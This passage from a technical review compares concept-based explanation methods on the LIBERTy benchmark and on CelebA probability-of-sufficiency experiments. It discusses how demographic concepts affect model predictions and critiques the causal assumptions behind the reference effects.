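| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching with a sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
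| Matching with pre-trained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Matching with fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – |

LEACE, a newer method related to INLP, removes linear information about a concept from the activations in one step. Its results cover only the symptom dataset and the three fine-tuned models, so its averages are not directly comparable with those of the other methods.

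The best-scoring method compares texts by their activations in a copy of DeBERTa that Toker and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same prediction task. When the model being explained is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which has a very similar architecture to that copy and learned the same task, the method's order-faithfulness is 0.10 higher than that of the next-best method. When the model is GPT-4o, the gap is only 0.02. An auditor of an unfamiliar commercial model should expect a gap closer to 0.02.

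Its low error is also somewhat puzzling. Two texts that a network trained on the task represents similarly should get similar predictions, so matching them should underestimate the effects. Toker and colleagues suggest that the network has learned which similarities matter for the task, but this does not explain why the estimates are not too small.

Language-model edits did much worse than they had on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the causal structure, since Gemini-1.5-Pro, which made the edits, could only guess how a change in one concept would affect the others. This cannot be the whole explanation. In the symptom dataset, five of the seven symptoms influence no other concept, so a simple edit should be correct for them. Yet the edits did worst there, with an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

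The score for Llama-3.1's diagnoses was only 0.10, far below what guessing would give. Ties are one likely cause. If neither of two edits changes Llama's output, the predicted effects are equal, which counts as an error whenever the true effects differ. Matching averages over three different texts, so it rarely produces exact ties.

The choice of prompt may also have made the edits slightly worse. In a trial of four prompts on the personal statements, the highest-scoring one listed all the concepts and let Gemini adjust those that depended on the changed concept. Its order-faithfulness was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the prompt that Toker and colleagues called the best and used everywhere else.

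### Where ConceptSHAP ranked concepts

Toker and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP only as a global method and only on the three fine-tuned models, so the next table shows every method's global order-faithfulness averaged over those three models.

| Method | Violence | Symptoms | Personal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model edits | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
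| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Matching with a sentence encoder | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Matching with pre-trained DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Matching with fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

ConceptSHAP scored below 0.5 on every dataset, so there is no sign that it recovered the ranking by causal effect. This does not prove that it is worse than a random ranking, because with seven or eight concepts a single random ranking often orders 0.35 or 0.65 of the pairs correctly.

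The earlier film-review experiment showed that ConceptSHAP scores need not follow a concept's effect on the output. The result is therefore more a reason not to read the scores as effects than evidence of a faulty calculation.

LIBERTy also provides little evidence about TCAV. Its concept vectors came from TCAV's linear classifiers, but its scores did not use the gradient of the output along those vectors. LIBERTy therefore compares matching with methods that read or alter activations, and of the two benchmarks, only CEBaB tests TCAV's sensitivities.

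### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also used the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly a concept affects each model's predictions. They summed the absolute changes in the class probabilities for each pair, then averaged these sums. The last row of the table gives the effect on the correct label according to the causal model for personal statements.

| Model | Race | Gender | Age | Education |
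|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 1.297 |
| T5 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 1.143 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.679 |
| Correct label | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 1.357 |

Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o reacted less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models did. Toker and colleagues believe that developers trained the two models to behave this way. They summarize this as a finding about proprietary models, but GPT-4o was the only proprietary model they tested, since Llama's weights are public. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

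Their interpretation also leaves out mediation. In this causal model, race and gender affect an applicant's quality only through education. A model whose output depended on degrees but not directly on gender would still change its output when changing the gender also changed the degree. Education affected GPT-4o's output only half as much as it affected the correct label, which alone would reduce the effects of race and gender on the output. The effect of gender on GPT-4o's output was 31% of the effect of education, compared with 27% for the correct label. For race, the figures were 61% and 47%. These numbers give no reason to think that GPT-4o specifically reduced the influence of race or gender.

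The interviews with nurses offer better support. GPT-4o's sensitivity to the nurse's department was 1.203, close to the department's effect of 1.232 on the correct label. For gender, its sensitivity was 0.594, compared with an effect of 1.271 on the label, and for age it was 0.300, compared with 1.154. But its sensitivity to race was 0.724, above the effect of 0.484 on the label. Some of that may again be indirect, since race affects the department in this causal model. GPT-4o was also given none of the training examples, so it could not have learned the invented rules linking age and gender to violence. Comparing it with a version from before its safety training would help to show whether its low sensitivity to age and gender comes from not having learned these rules or from being trained not to use such attributes.

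Llama-3.1's sensitivity to each of the seven concepts in the interviews was between 0.208 and 0.227. Such uniform values suggest that the model reacted mostly to the rewording of each text and hardly at all to the concepts. The scores are based on absolute changes, which cannot cancel out, so accidental changes in wording raise every score in the table to some extent.

### The probability of sufficiency

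An average effect does not say how often a concept would change the model's decision. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, published in December, score concepts by the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(ŷ would be +1 under do(c = 1) | ŷ = −1, c = 0)

Among inputs that lack both the concept and the prediction, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share for which adding the concept would produce the prediction. Feng and colleagues instead measure sufficiency as the share of striped images that the model classifies as zebras. To find the PS of stripes, an analyst would have to add stripes to plain horses, sofas and every other unstriped image that the model doesn't classify as a zebra.

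In the grass example, the PS of cows for "farm" is 0 if cows do not affect grass. If farmers sow grass wherever they keep cows, the PS is the probability that a bare place without a cow would have grass if it had one. We know that 90% of places would have grass with a cow and that 90% would be bare without one, so between 80% and 90% of places must meet both conditions. The PS therefore lies between 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 and 1. Narrowing this range requires knowing which places would change if a cow were added.

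The method of Bjøru and colleagues gives one number if the analyst specifies a complete causal model, and an interval if the analyst supplies only the causal graph and data. In both cases it needs a generator that can change the concepts in an input, but it needs only predictions from the model being explained.

The method was tested on two classifiers of CelebA portraits. One predicted whether the dataset labelled a person as young, and the other whether it labelled the person as attractive. The portraits were edited with StarGAN, an image generator. Among people whom the first classifier classified as young, adding grey hair was enough to change the prediction for 32% (58% of men and 18% of women). Adding glasses was enough for only 0.2%.

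The estimated effect of a concept depends on the causal graph, as one portrait of a woman shows. When StarGAN aged her without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still classified her as young. When it also added grey hair, glasses or both, she was classified as old. The assumed graph has age influencing both grey hair and glasses, so the PS of ageing was 0.121, with an interval of 0.121 to 0.138. If the concepts were independent, it would be 0. The graph also affected the result for makeup with the second classifier. Among young women without makeup whom it classified as unattractive, adding makeup was enough to change the prediction for 41.0% when the calculation included makeup's influence on the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and for 35.3% when it did not.

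Bjøru and colleagues also compared PS with TCAV for the attractiveness classifier. The table gives the results for men whom the classifier labelled unattractive. The PS values cover only young men, while the TCAV scores cover men of all ages. TCAV scores above 0.5 favour "attractive".

| Change | PS | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pointy nose | 0.306 | 0.646 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.147 | 0.714 |
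| Add a smile | 0.181 | 0.588 |
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.003 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.214 | 0.011 |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 0.109 | 0.292 |
| Add a five o'clock shadow | 0.117 | 0.251 |

The gap may arise partly because TCAV counts any effect, however small, while PS counts only changes that cross the decision boundary. This could explain why adding arched eyebrows had a high TCAV score and almost no PS, but not why removing them had the opposite pattern. The two methods disagree about the direction of the effect for arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows and five o'clock shadow, and agree for the other three concepts.

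Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts distort the TCAV scores, whereas their own edits change only the eyebrows. The results for women raise doubts about this. Adding a five o'clock shadow changed the classifier's prediction to "attractive" for 13.9% of the young women it had classified as unattractive. It seems more likely that StarGAN also altered something else, perhaps by smoothing the skin. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can make a person who is almost old look younger even when the age label stays the same. Passing each portrait through the generator with all its concepts unchanged, and counting how many predictions change, would show how much of each score comes from the editing itself.

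### What the reference effects assume

Every reference effect in these studies depends on a decision about what should change along with the concept. Bjøru and colleagues learned the graph for CelebA mostly from correlations and used a language model to choose the direction of the arrows. The graph included an arrow from gender to smiling. They defend it as shorthand for social expectations, but concede that how people selected the photographs could also explain the correlation. In that case, an intervention on gender should not change how often people smile. They assume that the graph is right when they compute their intervals, so the intervals do not cover this uncertainty.

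LIBERTy's graphs are also simplifications. The formula for education codes race as a number (0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White, 3 for Asian), and each step adds the same amount of schooling. Toker and colleagues reply that this does not matter, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model and not to society. This is a good defence of the individual comparisons, since the explained model did produce both outputs, but a weaker defence of the ranking of methods. Matching draws its texts from the same artificial population as the reference pairs, where mediators change together with the concept. An auditor interested in the direct effect of gender would want the mediators to stay fixed, and careful edits might then do better than loose matching.

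The benchmark does not consistently penalise methods for estimating the wrong effect. Matching on predicted concepts requires the two texts to agree on all other concepts, including mediators, with at most one exception, so in principle it estimates a direct effect. Yet it was among the better methods at predicting total effects.

Synthetic texts can also lack some of the intended concept values, in which case they do not fully reflect the intervention. Thirteen people who read samples from LIBERTy found 94% of the intended values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements. GPT-4o, one of the explained models, also classified texts that it had written itself, which might make its responses to them unusual.

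The pairs also differ in details that are not supposed to change. In a published example, a male nurse becomes female and, as a result, moves from psychiatry to intensive care. The nurse's initial training also changes, from registered nurse to licensed practical nurse, although nothing in the causal model required it. Readers still rated such pairs 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible pair can differ in ways that affect the explained model's output. Rewriting a text with a different invented background but the same concept values would show how much the output changes when no concept does.
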